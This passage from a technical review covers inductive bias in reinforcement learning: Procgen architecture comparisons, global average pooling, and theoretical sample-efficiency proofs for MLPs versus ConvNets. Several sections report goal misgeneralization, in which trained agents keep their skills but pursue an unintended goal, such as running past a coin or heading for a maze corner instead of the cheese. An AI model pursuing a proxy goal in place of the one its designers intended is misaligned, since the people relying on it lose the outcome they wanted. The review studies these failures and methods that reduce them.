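Keshari also considered whether duplicate actions were the reason. In some games, several of the 15 actions do the same thing. In Miner, for example, three of them move the robot left. A policy could put most of its probability on going left but split it among those three actions, leaving some other action as the single most probable one. To check this, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the largest. Miner's return did not recover (it was 0.47), so getting stuck is the more likely reason, although the check was only approximate.

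How the agent chooses actions can also change the gap between training and test returns. In Heist at 8 million steps, the gap was 1.54 when the agent sampled its actions and 0.71 when it always took the most probable one. With the most probable action, returns on both training and test levels fell below those of a random policy, so the smaller gap doesn't indicate better generalization.

Keshari examined the code behind twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled actions for agents trained with PPO or similar methods, though nine did not explicitly choose sampling at test time. Trumpp and colleagues' project was among the eleven, so they at least selected actions the same way for both of the PPO networks they compared.

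These results are limited because Keshari used one algorithm, half of the games, and, for most of those games, only three runs for each of two network designs. Eight million steps is also only about a third of the usual training length. The longer runs used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so longer training may not be the only reason Fruitbot's gap grew from 1.22 to 5.92 points. The Heist result is probably not specific to this setup, because according to Keshari, the held-out curve for easy Heist in the original Procgen paper ends near 2, which is also no better than random play.

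### Averaging in place of flattening

Testing whether inductive bias explains differences between games requires comparing at least two networks. Early comparisons on these games used the Impala-CNN and an older ConvNet with three convolutional layers. Cobbe and colleagues found that the Impala-CNN did better on held-out CoinRun levels at every training set size, from 100 levels to 16,000. But it also learned much faster when every level was new, so it may have done better because it was easier to train. On the full set of Procgen games, the older network almost completely failed to train.

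Trumpp and colleagues made a smaller change that left training scores nearly equal. They replaced the flattening step in the Impala-CNN with global average pooling and called the new network Impoola-CNN. They got the idea from a programming mistake. Their code was meant to remove weights throughout the Impala-CNN during training, but it removed them only from the dense layer after the flattening step, and the agent still played well.

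Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its mean. If F is a feature map with H rows and W columns, the dense layer receives

$$g = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} F_{ij}.$$

The last feature maps in the Impala-CNN are 8 × 8. If a filter's pattern appears once, giving an output of 1 in one cell and 0 elsewhere, the map's mean is 1/64 regardless of which cell contains the 1. The dense layer therefore receives information about whether the pattern is present and roughly how often it occurs, but not where.

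As in the small grid example, this loses little if the filters have already related the objects to each other, and here they can do so across the whole picture. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* that a cell in the last feature map can draw on a region 141 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the picture.

The network retains some information about position, partly because of the image's edges and partly because it shrinks the image in three steps before the last feature maps. With this shrinking, a small shift in the image can change the values in those maps as well as where they appear.

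The change makes the network much smaller. The table lists parameter counts at width 2, which has twice as many filters per layer as the basic design.

| At width 2 | Flattening (Impala) | Averaging (Impoola) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers entering the dense layer | 4,096 | 64 |
| Parameters in that layer | 1,048,832 | 16,640 |
| All other parameters | 392,848 | 392,848 |
| Total | 1,441,680 | 409,488 |

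Trumpp and colleagues trained both networks with PPO on all 16 games, with five runs per game. They combined the normalized scores into an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. At the easy setting, the averaging networks scored higher than the flattening networks on held-out levels, while training scores were similar. The largest averaging network (width 4) scored 17% higher on held-out levels than the largest flattening network (width 3) and had 35% fewer parameters.

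In the hard setting, the averaging network also scored higher on the training levels, so the held-out scores there reflect both better learning and better generalization.

### Measuring how much a shift changes the policy

To see whether averaging made the agents less dependent on position, Trumpp and colleagues measured translation sensitivity. They took a picture o, shifted its contents to get a picture To, and added up the changes in the probabilities of all the actions:

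$$s = \sum_a \bigl|\pi(a \mid o) - \pi(a \mid To)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a policy assigns three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 before the shift, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 after it. The sensitivity is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1. A score of 0 means the shift didn't change the probabilities, and the maximum is 2.

The researchers used Bigfish because they could draw its fish and background separately. They kept the background still and moved all the fish together, by up to 8 pixels in each direction. The agent always started near the centre with other fish in view, and no fish left the picture. The distances between the fish stayed the same, so a good policy should usually respond the same way before and after the shift.

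The averaging network was much less sensitive than the flattening network, and two variants fell in between. One kept the largest value of each feature map instead of the mean. The other averaged each quarter of the map separately, leaving a 2 × 2 grid that preserved some information about position.

This confirms that averaging changes the policy in the expected way, but the researchers measured sensitivity in only one game. It does not show that lower sensitivity causes better generalization. A low score is also ambiguous, because a policy that gives every action about the same probability in every situation gets one too. A stronger test would measure sensitivity in all 16 games and check whether averaging helps most where it reduces sensitivity most.

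### Games that keep the agent in the centre

In the Procgen games CoinRun, Ninja, Jumper and Caveflyer, the picture scrolls to keep the agent in the middle. Each position in the picture therefore corresponds to a fixed place relative to the agent, which makes the flattening network's separate weights for each position useful, as an MLP's are in an agent-centred grid. Bigfish doesn't scroll, so the network has to learn the same relation between two fish again in each part of the picture.

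If this difference matters, averaging should help more in the other 12 games than in these four, where it might even hurt. The results roughly fit this prediction. The largest gains from averaging came in games without an agent-centred view, while the flattening network did better in CoinRun and Ninja, especially early in training.

Caveflyer was an exception, because flattening had no advantage there despite the agent-centred view. In CoinRun, the training curve suggested that the flattening network was overfitting.

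The variant with the 2 × 2 grid gives more detailed support. In games without an agent-centred view, it did better than flattening but worse than full averaging. In agent-centred games, it did as well as flattening. Compared with full averaging, keeping a little information about position hurt performance in the first group of games and helped in the second.

Network size does not easily explain this pattern. At width 2, a 2 × 2 grid sends 256 numbers to the dense layer, for a total of about 459,000 parameters. That is 12% more than the full-averaging network has and less than a third of the flattening network's total. Yet in the agent-centred games, the 2 × 2 variant performed like the flattening network.

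The results at the hard setting fit the match explanation less well. In agent-centred games, the flattening network's advantage shrank and the averaging network ended with higher scores. Under a simple version of the explanation, the advantage should last as long as the agent stays in the centre. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that information about position helps early in training but later leads to overfitting. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the curves.

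The games differ in more than their view. Three of the four agent-centred games are platform games with a single reward at the end. A network might do well in them because of how jumping works or because rewards are rare, rather than because of where the agent appears on screen. Four games are probably too few to separate these causes.

Position in the picture can matter even when the view is not centred on the agent. Heist uses the top right corner to show the keys the agent holds, and Plunder, a game about pirate ships, uses the bottom left corner to show which ships to attack. A network that ignored position entirely would confuse a key in the corner with a key in the maze, so averaging could do some harm in these games.

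Changing the view within a single game would be a better test. Ye and colleagues did this with one network and found that the best view varied between games. The missing experiment would train both the flattening and the averaging network on two versions of Bigfish, one with a fixed background and one with the agent in the centre. The rules and rewards would be the same in both versions, so if averaging's lead shrank when the agent was in the centre, the type of game could not be the reason.

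Research on data augmentation also suggests that ignoring position helps more in some games than in others. Training on randomly cropped images, which show the same objects in different places, can teach an agent to tolerate shifts in position. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that cropping was the best augmentation for eight Procgen games, while other augmentations were better for the rest. A method that automatically chose an augmentation for each game did better than using cropping for every game. The eight games don't correspond neatly to the 12 that lack an agent-centred view, although cropping may have helped in some games where it wasn't the best choice.

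### Fewer weights as a rival explanation

Averaging also removes about a million parameters at width 2, which may help for reasons unrelated to position. Sokar and Castro (2025) studied the same change at about the same time in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue instead that large agents learn badly when too many connections join the convolutional layers to the first dense layer, and that averaging works because it leaves only a few, well-organized connections.

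Most of their evidence comes from Atari games played by Rainbow, an agent that learns to estimate the value of each action. Enlarging only the first dense layer reduced performance about as much as enlarging the whole network. Removing 90% of the connections into that layer restored much of the lost performance, even when they chose the connections at random before training.

Removing connections at random made the layer smaller and improved the agents, even though the remaining connections were still tied to particular positions in the picture. But averaging worked better than any form of removal, so its benefit may come partly from the smaller layer and partly from treating all positions alike.

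Sokar and Castro also scored their agents on the same Atari games the agents had trained on. Averaging raised scores even without held-out levels, so it must help learning as well as generalization. The researchers also tried Rainbow on Procgen and found that averaging improved enlarged networks there too.

Trumpp and colleagues tested a similar idea on Procgen in 2026. They kept the flattening step but reduced the dense layer after it from 256 units to 50, which lowered training scores but raised held-out scores. Each of the 50 units still had a separate weight for every position, so the gain can't have come from ignoring position. The narrower layer seems to leave the agent less room to memorize.

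Adding another block of convolutional layers to the flattening network shrinks the last feature maps further before flattening, and this helped more than the narrow layer did. Larger filters, which widen the region each cell draws on, did not help. Full averaging still gave the best overall held-out score. The 17% gain reported in 2025 is therefore an upper estimate of what lower sensitivity to position contributed, and nobody has worked out how much of it came from the smaller layer.

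Another possible cause is inactive units, whose output stays near zero whatever the agent sees. In the 2025 experiments, the share of inactive units in the second convolutional layer rose during training in the network with flattening and fell in the one with averaging. Both networks ended with about the same share in the dense layer. Sokar and Castro found most of the inactive units in the dense layer, but they used a different algorithm and a much larger layer. Inactive units could be either a cause or a result of poor training.

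Unstable training probably does not explain the whole difference at the easy setting, where the two networks had nearly equal training scores. It is a more likely explanation at the hard setting, where the flattening network also did worse on the levels it trained on. Excess weights would explain the easy setting well, since they would let the network memorize 200 levels without learning rules that apply to new levels.

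But an excess of weights should hurt in every game, including those with an agent-centred view. That excess does not explain why flattening did better in CoinRun and Ninja, or why the 2 × 2 grid, with a third as many parameters, did as well as flattening in the agent-centred games. Those results are the best evidence on Procgen that the match between a network and a game matters. They come from learning curves for three games with five runs each, and one game, Caveflyer, does not follow the pattern.

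### Sharper pictures and later networks

The 2026 experiments also varied the image size from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels. The researchers wrote Procgen-HD, a version of Procgen that draws the same levels in more detail without showing any more of them. At the usual 64 × 64, it is hard to see which way the agent's fish faces in Bigfish.

At the easy setting, training scores were about 0.9 for most combinations of network and picture size. The averaging network's best held-out score was 0.674, with 112 × 112 pictures. This was 28% higher than the flattening network's best, 0.527, with 80 × 80 pictures. At width 4, sharper pictures reduced the averaging network's gap between training and held-out scores from about 0.30 to 0.23. Its training scores barely changed, so most of the improvement was in generalization.

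The level of image detail is part of the agent's interface, which can be a source of inductive bias. More detailed images helped most in Dodgeball, Starpilot, Maze and Heist, where the agent has to pick out small or distant objects, and helped little in CoinRun, Chaser and Jumper.

An agent that can't make out an important detail might still recognize a training level from its general appearance and repeat what worked there. It would then score well in training but fail on new levels, where it would need that detail to choose the right action. Some of the variation between games may come from details the agent can't see in the picture, but this can't be the main reason in every game. In hard Starpilot, training and held-out scores rose together as the pictures got sharper, and the gap between them stayed small throughout, so the extra detail mostly helped the agent learn.

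The sharper pictures also weakened the exception for agent-centred games. Flattening still had some advantage in such games at the usual size, but in Ninja the trend favoured averaging as the pictures grew. The agent stays in the centre at every picture size, so the centred view alone can't explain the change.

The flattening network also grows with picture size, which puts it at an increasing disadvantage. With 96 × 96 pictures and width 3, it has about 4.4 million parameters, 80% of them in the dense layer, while the averaging network has about 900,000 at every picture size. A fair test of the view would need to keep the dense layer the same size.

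Keshari compared the Impala-CNN with a network that combines coarse and fine feature maps before the dense layer and has somewhat fewer parameters. After 8 million steps, which network scored higher on held-out levels depended on the game. In CoinRun, the Impala-CNN scored 6.35 and the combined design 5.10. In Bigfish, the Impala-CNN scored 1.22 and the combined design 4.42.

The same ranking appeared in training, so this may not be the crossed result that an explanation based on inductive bias needs. The returns on training levels were 6.51 and 4.97 in CoinRun, and 2.10 and 6.70 in Bigfish. The two networks differed in how well they learned each game, and three runs per network and game are too few to conclude much more about generalization.

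In Heist after 25 million steps, the combined design's gap was 1.06 points smaller than the Impala-CNN's, a statistically clear difference. More than a third of that difference came from the combined design's lower returns on the training levels. On held-out levels, the combined design averaged about 3.3 and the Impala-CNN about 2.7, and neither result was distinguishable from the 3.15 that an agent earns by acting at random.

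## Mazes with two possible goals

The comparisons so far measure how well agents do on new levels. Researchers can also test which rule an agent has learned. They train it on levels where two rules earn the same return, such as "reach the cheese" and "go to the top right corner", and then test it on levels where the rules lead to different places. The training return can't explain why the agent follows one rule and not the other. If agents consistently follow the same rule, the cause must be their inductive bias or the way the training levels present the two goals, for instance if one is harder to see.

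### Coins and corners

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran such tests in modified Procgen games. They used PPO to train networks based on the Impala-CNN for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. With that many levels, the agents are unlikely to have failed because they memorized layouts.

In CoinRun, the coin is worth 10 points and always lies at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward. In the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place within the agent's reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

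The usual CoinRun test can't detect this, because the coin lies at the right end of the held-out levels too. An agent that only runs right would generalize perfectly. The gap that Cobbe and colleagues measured in CoinRun may therefore be small partly because running right is easy to learn.

The coin had some effect on the agents, since they missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

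Langosco and colleagues also compared the actor, which chooses actions, with the critic, which predicts future reward. Across 950 images, the critic predicted the most reward at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no clear difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran on through it in all 114 cases. The actor and critic learned different rules even though they shared convolutional layers and trained on the same levels, so those layers and levels can't fully determine which rule a network learns.

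The results were similar in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at a random place in a region around the corner. Going to the corner then no longer guaranteed the reward, but agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large. Heading toward the corner may still have been a useful way to start, since the cheese was always near it.

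Policies without convolutional filters can also depend on fixed positions. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision tree, a policy made of readable if-then tests, that solved a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree got stuck when either the goal or the lava moved.

### Both rules in one network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined 15 of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The networks differed in the size of the region where the cheese appeared in training, which ranged from a single cell in the top right corner to a 15 × 15 square. The networks trained with the two smallest regions, 1 × 1 and 2 × 2, did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 cells. Those trained with larger regions pursued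 it in some mazes but not in others.

The researchers mostly studied the network for the 5 × 5 region. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate at some point, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or from the point where the paths separate.

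For that last distance, both the number of steps and the straight-line distance helped the prediction. An efficient agent would consider only the number of steps, because walls can make a nearby piece of cheese slow to reach. This network apparently also responded to how close the cheese looked in the picture.

The network has 128 feature maps about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid. Mini and colleagues found 11 that tracked the location of the cheese. They tested these maps by replacing their values with values from another maze. The most probable move at the point where the paths separate changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

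Raising just one of the 32,768 values in this layer often sent the agent towards the matching place in the maze. This worked less well for places far from the path to the corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than changing all 11 maps, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

The researchers could also make the agent less drawn to the cheese by subtracting the difference between the network's internal values with and without cheese. A similar change made it more drawn to the corner, and both changes worked when combined. So the network had learned something of both rules, and the maze affected which one it followed.

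Weight sharing may explain part of this. A filter that detects cheese near the corner can detect it anywhere. But after the last feature maps, the Impala-CNN has separate weights for each position, so training with cheese in one region does little to train the network's response to cheese elsewhere. This could favour the corner rule. Training the averaging network from the Procgen experiments on the same mazes would help test this explanation. With only one architecture tested, the results show that agents prefer a rule but not which part of the agent causes the preference.

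### Colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues designed another maze in which the training goal, a yellow diagonal line, was placed at random, so the agent could not rely on position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

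Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. Shrinking the picture to the agent's 64 × 64 pixels made the line disappear in about half of the levels and the gem in about a fifth, so sometimes the gem was the only object the agent could see.

They built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, pure colours and shapes that stayed visible. They trained five groups of 100 agents and one group of 512. Agents in the same group differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 test levels for each pair of objects. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of levels counts as a full preference.

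Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The explanation probably lies in how the network receives colour. A picture arrives as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so on a black background the objects appear as follows:

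| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green colour channel. An agent that relies on green can't detect a red line, so it goes to the gem, and one that relies on red can't detect a green line. An apparent preference for colour over shape may therefore come from an arbitrary choice of channel.

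To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. How often an agent chose the green line explained 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the channel matters a lot but isn't the whole explanation.

The backgrounds in the training levels also affected the agents' behavior. Agents treated red and green lines quite differently with the original textured backgrounds, but much more alike with black ones. The textures contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which can make an object easier to see in one color channel.

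The agents in each group had the same architecture and training algorithm and trained on the same kind of level, but they still made different choices. Architecture alone therefore does not determine which rule an agent learns, although it may make some rules rare. Of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background could find it only through the red channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected them all to learn the same rule. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, a result that remains unexplained.

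Training may turn small random differences between seeds into large ones. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a simplified learner that follows rule i with probability w_i, and whose training changes only these probabilities. If r_i is the average reward of rule i and r̄ is the learner's current average, training changes the score η_i that determines w_i at the rate

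$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

If two rules both earn the highest reward r*, the difference between their scores changes at the rate (w_1 − w_2)(r* − r̄). While the learner still sometimes follows worse rules, r̄ is below r*, so whichever of the two starts ahead increases its lead. The paper's experiments used language models, and a maze agent doesn't literally choose from a fixed list of rules, so this is only a possible reason for the differences between seeds.

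### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young (2026) used a larger set of mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, some with one goal and others with two in succession, and then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. After training on a single goal, agents tended to pursue objects that shared the goal's shape more than objects that shared its colour.

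Several differences could explain why this result is the opposite of the one from 2021. Brown and Young used larger pictures of small mazes. In the largest of the earlier mazes, a visible object covered only one to four pixels, too few to show much of its shape. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents usually chose the yellow gem over the red line even when the shapes were clear. Brown and Young also used red, blue or black goals, not yellow ones.

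Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. The researchers used some of an agent's choices to give each object a single score, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts preferences from an agent's training history. In a simplified form of the model, each feature k has a salience s_k, which determines how quickly an agent learns to value it. After training on one goal, the value of a new object is

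$$\frac{\text{value of new object}}{\text{value of trained goal}} = \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{shared features}} s_k^2}{\sum_{k \in \text{goal's features}} s_k^2}.$$

For example, if the goal is a red cross and the saliences are 2 for shape and 1 for colour, a blue cross has 4/5 of the goal's value and a red ring has 1/5. In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another.

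Agents that trained on two goals kept some preference for the first one. If both goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's other feature. The model predicted these agents' preferences well even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on a single goal. This is closer to a real test of inductive bias than to an explanation after the fact, although the saliences still came from agents with the same architecture. Brown and Young also used only one seed for each training history, so the experiment can't show how much preferences vary by chance.

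### When a simpler rule wins

Langosco and colleagues suggested that agents tend to learn rules that are simpler for the network or that earn reward more often. To test the first idea, researchers need a way to measure simplicity.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, used the local learning coefficient, λ. Roughly, λ is low when many small changes to a network's weights leave its return almost the same. They proved that, after n episodes, an idealized learner favours the policy with the lowest value of

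$$F = nG + \lambda \log n,$$

where smaller terms are left out and G is the policy's regret, meaning the best possible return minus its own. If two policies have equal regret, the simpler one has the lower F. If the more complex policy has lower regret, it wins once n exceeds a critical value n*:

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{difference in } \lambda}{\text{difference in } G}.$$

For example, suppose going to the cheese has a λ 20 higher than going to the corner, and the corner rule's regret is 0.1 higher. The ratio of these differences is 200, so the learner switches to the cheese after about 1,460 episodes. If levels where the two rules lead to different places become ten times rarer, the difference in regret falls to 0.01 and the learner switches after about 19,800 episodes. If there are no such levels, the learner never switches.

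In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) predict a similar change in supervised learning, with networks moving from simple shortcuts to more complex features as they get more data.

Elliott and colleagues tested their prediction in an open 11 × 11 grid. In one run, the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random place in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to move towards the top left, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated λ rose. In the first phase, λ was about 28.4, with a spread of 5.7 across 25 seeds.

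These results support the idea that agents learn simple policies before complex ones, but the policies compared earned different returns. A direct test would measure λ for two rules with equal returns and check whether agents learn the one with the lower λ. The theory also describes an idealized learner, whose exact relation to ordinary training is still unknown.

### Training on the worst cases

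Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many levels must give two rules different returns before an agent learns the intended rule. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the two rules' returns differ in only 1% of levels, an agent that follows the wrong rule loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best return may therefore produce an agent that follows either rule.

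The experiments used three grid worlds. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner of a maze. In another, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and their shared position in the maze varies. In the third, agents earn rewards by opening chests with keys. The training levels mostly have few keys and many chests, so agents may learn to collect every key even when a few would be enough.

With ordinary training, agents learned the intended rule in the corner and key games only if about 10% of levels separated it from the wrong rule, but 1% was enough in the dish game. All three games used the same kind of network, so the environment also affects how strongly an agent favours the wrong rule. In the dish game, agents practise walking to every part of the maze, which may make the intended rule easier to learn.

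The researchers then tried methods that train more often on levels where the agent's regret is high. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods repeat those levels. They all worked in the corner game when only 1% of levels distinguished the rules. The most successful version also made small changes to the levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three games even when only 0.001% of the original levels distinguished the rules.

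Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved that an agent that comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret will earn a return within ε of the best on any mix of the available levels. In practice, the methods have to find the difficult levels and detect that the agent is doing badly on them. In the key game, a version that estimated the best possible return from the agent's own experience did worse than ordinary training. Chests were rare in the levels that separated the rules, so the agent seldom earned a high return there by chance, and this version underestimated its regret.

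## What has been proved about networks that fit their task

The comparisons so far come from particular games and mazes, and most could have other explanations. A proof can rule those out, but only for tasks simple enough to analyse. Researchers have proved that some networks need far fewer examples than others when their structure suits the task, and that a network with the wrong structure built in can't reduce its error below a certain level.

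### Training an MLP on scrambled inputs

Since a ConvNet is an MLP with some weights removed and the rest shared, a wide enough MLP can imitate any ConvNet. The ConvNet's advantage therefore can't come from the functions it can represent. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, concluded that a proof has to treat the architecture and the training algorithm together. (This is not the group that trained networks on noisy labels.)

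Their proof relies on a symmetry of MLP training. An input of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and an orthogonal transformation R rotates or reflects that space without changing any distances. Swapping two pixels of an image is one such transformation. Another replaces two pixels x₁ and x₂ with the blends (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. These transformations include far more than rotating the image, and most of them turn it into what looks like noise.

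Suppose someone applies the same R to every training and test input. The first layer of an MLP multiplies the input by a weight matrix W. If the starting weights had been WRᵀ, the layer's output would be what it was before:

$$(W R^{\mathsf T})(R x) = W x.$$

The errors are then the same too, and each update differs only by the factor Rᵀ, so the two training runs stay in step to the end. The starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution, which makes WRᵀ exactly as likely as W. If 𝒜(S) is the network that results from training on the examples S, then

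$$\mathcal{A}\bigl(\{(R x_i, y_i)\}\bigr)(R x) \;\overset{d}{=}\; \mathcal{A}\bigl(\{(x_i, y_i)\}\bigr)(x),$$

where the sign in the middle means that both sides have the same probability distribution. This property is orthogonal equivariance. It holds for MLPs of any depth and width under gradient descent, with or without momentum. ConvNets don't have it, because scrambling the pixels destroys the neighbourhoods that their filters rely on.

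An MLP trained this way does no better on the natural version of a task than on any scrambled version. It has to be ready for all of them at once, and that costs examples. Li and colleagues calculated the cost for one constructed task. The input is 2d random numbers from a Gaussian distribution, and the label is

$$y = \operatorname{sign}\bigl[(x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2) - (x_{d+1}^2 + \dots + x_{2d}^2)\bigr],$$

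which says whether the first half of the list has larger squares in total than the second half. Any orthogonally equivariant learner needs on the order of d² examples to get its error below a certain fixed level. A two-layer ConvNet needs a number that depends on the desired accuracy but not on d.

The d² comes from the number of free angles in a rotation of d-dimensional space, which is d(d − 1)/2, or 4,950 when d is 100. The learner has to work out from the data which rotated version of the task it faces, and each label gives it at most one bit of information.

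The ConvNet in the proof squares each number, adds up the squares in each half, and compares the two sums. It has only a few quantities left to fit, however long the input is. This network fits its task more closely than a network would fit any game, but the same ranking also appeared with more ordinary networks. Li and colleagues trained small ConvNets with 10 channels and MLPs with thousands of hidden units to tell which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. The ConvNets did better on random noise and on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

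### One object in a 9 × 9 room

A simpler example from the same paper fits on a grid the size of the BASIC maze, with one object in one of the 81 cells. The input is +1 or −1 in that cell and 0 in all the others, and the label is the sign of the nonzero entry.

Orthogonal transformations preserve the inner products between inputs (multiply matching entries and add up). An orthogonally equivariant learner's prediction can therefore depend on a new input only through its inner products with the training inputs. If the object lies in a cell where it never lay in training, all those products are zero, whether the object is +1 or −1. The learner has nothing to go on and is wrong half the time. After it has seen m different cells, its error is at least

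$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl(1 - \frac{m}{81}\Bigr).$$

After the learner has seen 40 cells, 41 remain, and the error is at least 41/162, or about 25%. To get below 1%, the learner has to see 80 of the 81 cells. If the cells come up at random, that takes about 320 examples on average.

A network with one shared weight multiplies every cell by that weight and adds the results. A single example fixes the weight's sign, and the network is then right in all 81 cells.

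Mitchell's argument about learners without inductive bias had the same form. An MLP has an inductive bias, but in this task that bias doesn't help it with unseen cells.

The argument needs some changes for the maze experiments of 2018, which used the RMSProp optimizer. RMSProp divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. This treats each input coordinate separately, so blending two pixels changes how training goes, and orthogonal equivariance fails. Training is still equivariant to swapping inputs and to flipping the sign of an input. Li and colleagues list both symmetries for the related optimizers Adam and AdaGrad but don't list RMSProp. The same reasoning applies to RMSProp, because it uses one rule for every weight and sets the step size using only the squares of past gradients. For both symmetries to hold, the starting weights must be drawn independently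 from one distribution that is symmetric around zero.

In the signed example, swapping cells isn't enough for the proof, because the rule "add up all the cells and take the sign" solves the task and stays the same under any swap. The proof also needs sign flips. Flipping the sign of an unseen cell doesn't change the training data, since that cell was always 0, but it turns a test object of +1 into one of −1. The learner must treat the two alike, so it is wrong about one of them.

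The 2018 mazes used a separate grid for each kind of object instead of signs. If neither a diamond nor a bomb appeared in a given cell during training, the two inputs for that cell were always 0, and swapping them leaves the training data unchanged. So for this encoding, the swapping symmetry alone is enough to show that an MLP can't learn from its training which of the two objects is good and which is bad in that cell.

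Li and colleagues also analyzed a task in which a row of d pixels contains two white ones, either next to each other or with one pixel between them, and the label records which. They proved that a learner with only the swapping symmetry, such as the MLP, needs at least d/10 examples to reach an average error of 25%. A two-layer ConvNet reaches zero error with 99% probability after 9 examples, whatever the length of the row. The two numbers are about the same for 81 pixels, but for the 4,096 pixels of a 64 × 64 picture, the MLP needs at least 410 examples. This task is similar to what an agent has to learn about a bomb directly to its right, where only the relative position matters.

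### Locality and weight sharing taken apart

These proofs compare an MLP with a ConvNet, which differ in both locality and weight sharing. In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of the two by adding a locally connected network, which has locality but not weight sharing. They also objected that Li and colleagues' main task depends on how two halves of the input interact, which is not typical of images.

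In their own task, the input consists of k patches of d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by +1 or −1, and random noise of variance σ² is added to every patch. The label is the +1 or −1. The input is roughly like a picture with one meaningful object in an unpredictable place. Each network has one hidden layer with k units. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

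| Network | Weights | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | k²d | at least σ²k²d |
| Locally connected | kd | at least σ²kd, at most σ²k(k + d) |
| ConvNet | d | at most σ²(k + d) |

The lower limits hold for any training method that shares the network's symmetries. For the upper limits, Lahoti and colleagues analysed two steps of gradient descent with an activation function that helps filter out noise by removing small values.

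With 10 patches of 100 numbers and σ² = 1, the number of samples needed is on the order of 10,000 for the MLP, about 1,000 for the locally connected network and 110 for the ConvNet. The MLP needs more samples by a factor of k because it has to learn where the patches are, and by another factor of k because it has to learn the pattern separately in each one. Only the second factor applies to the locally connected network, and neither applies to the ConvNet.

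Locality and weight sharing thus help about equally in this task. In the image-recognition experiments on the same three kinds of network, locality helped much more than weight sharing. Weight sharing is unusually helpful here because the pattern is identical in every patch. If each patch had its own pattern, locality would still reduce the number of examples needed, but weight sharing would force one filter to detect several incompatible patterns.

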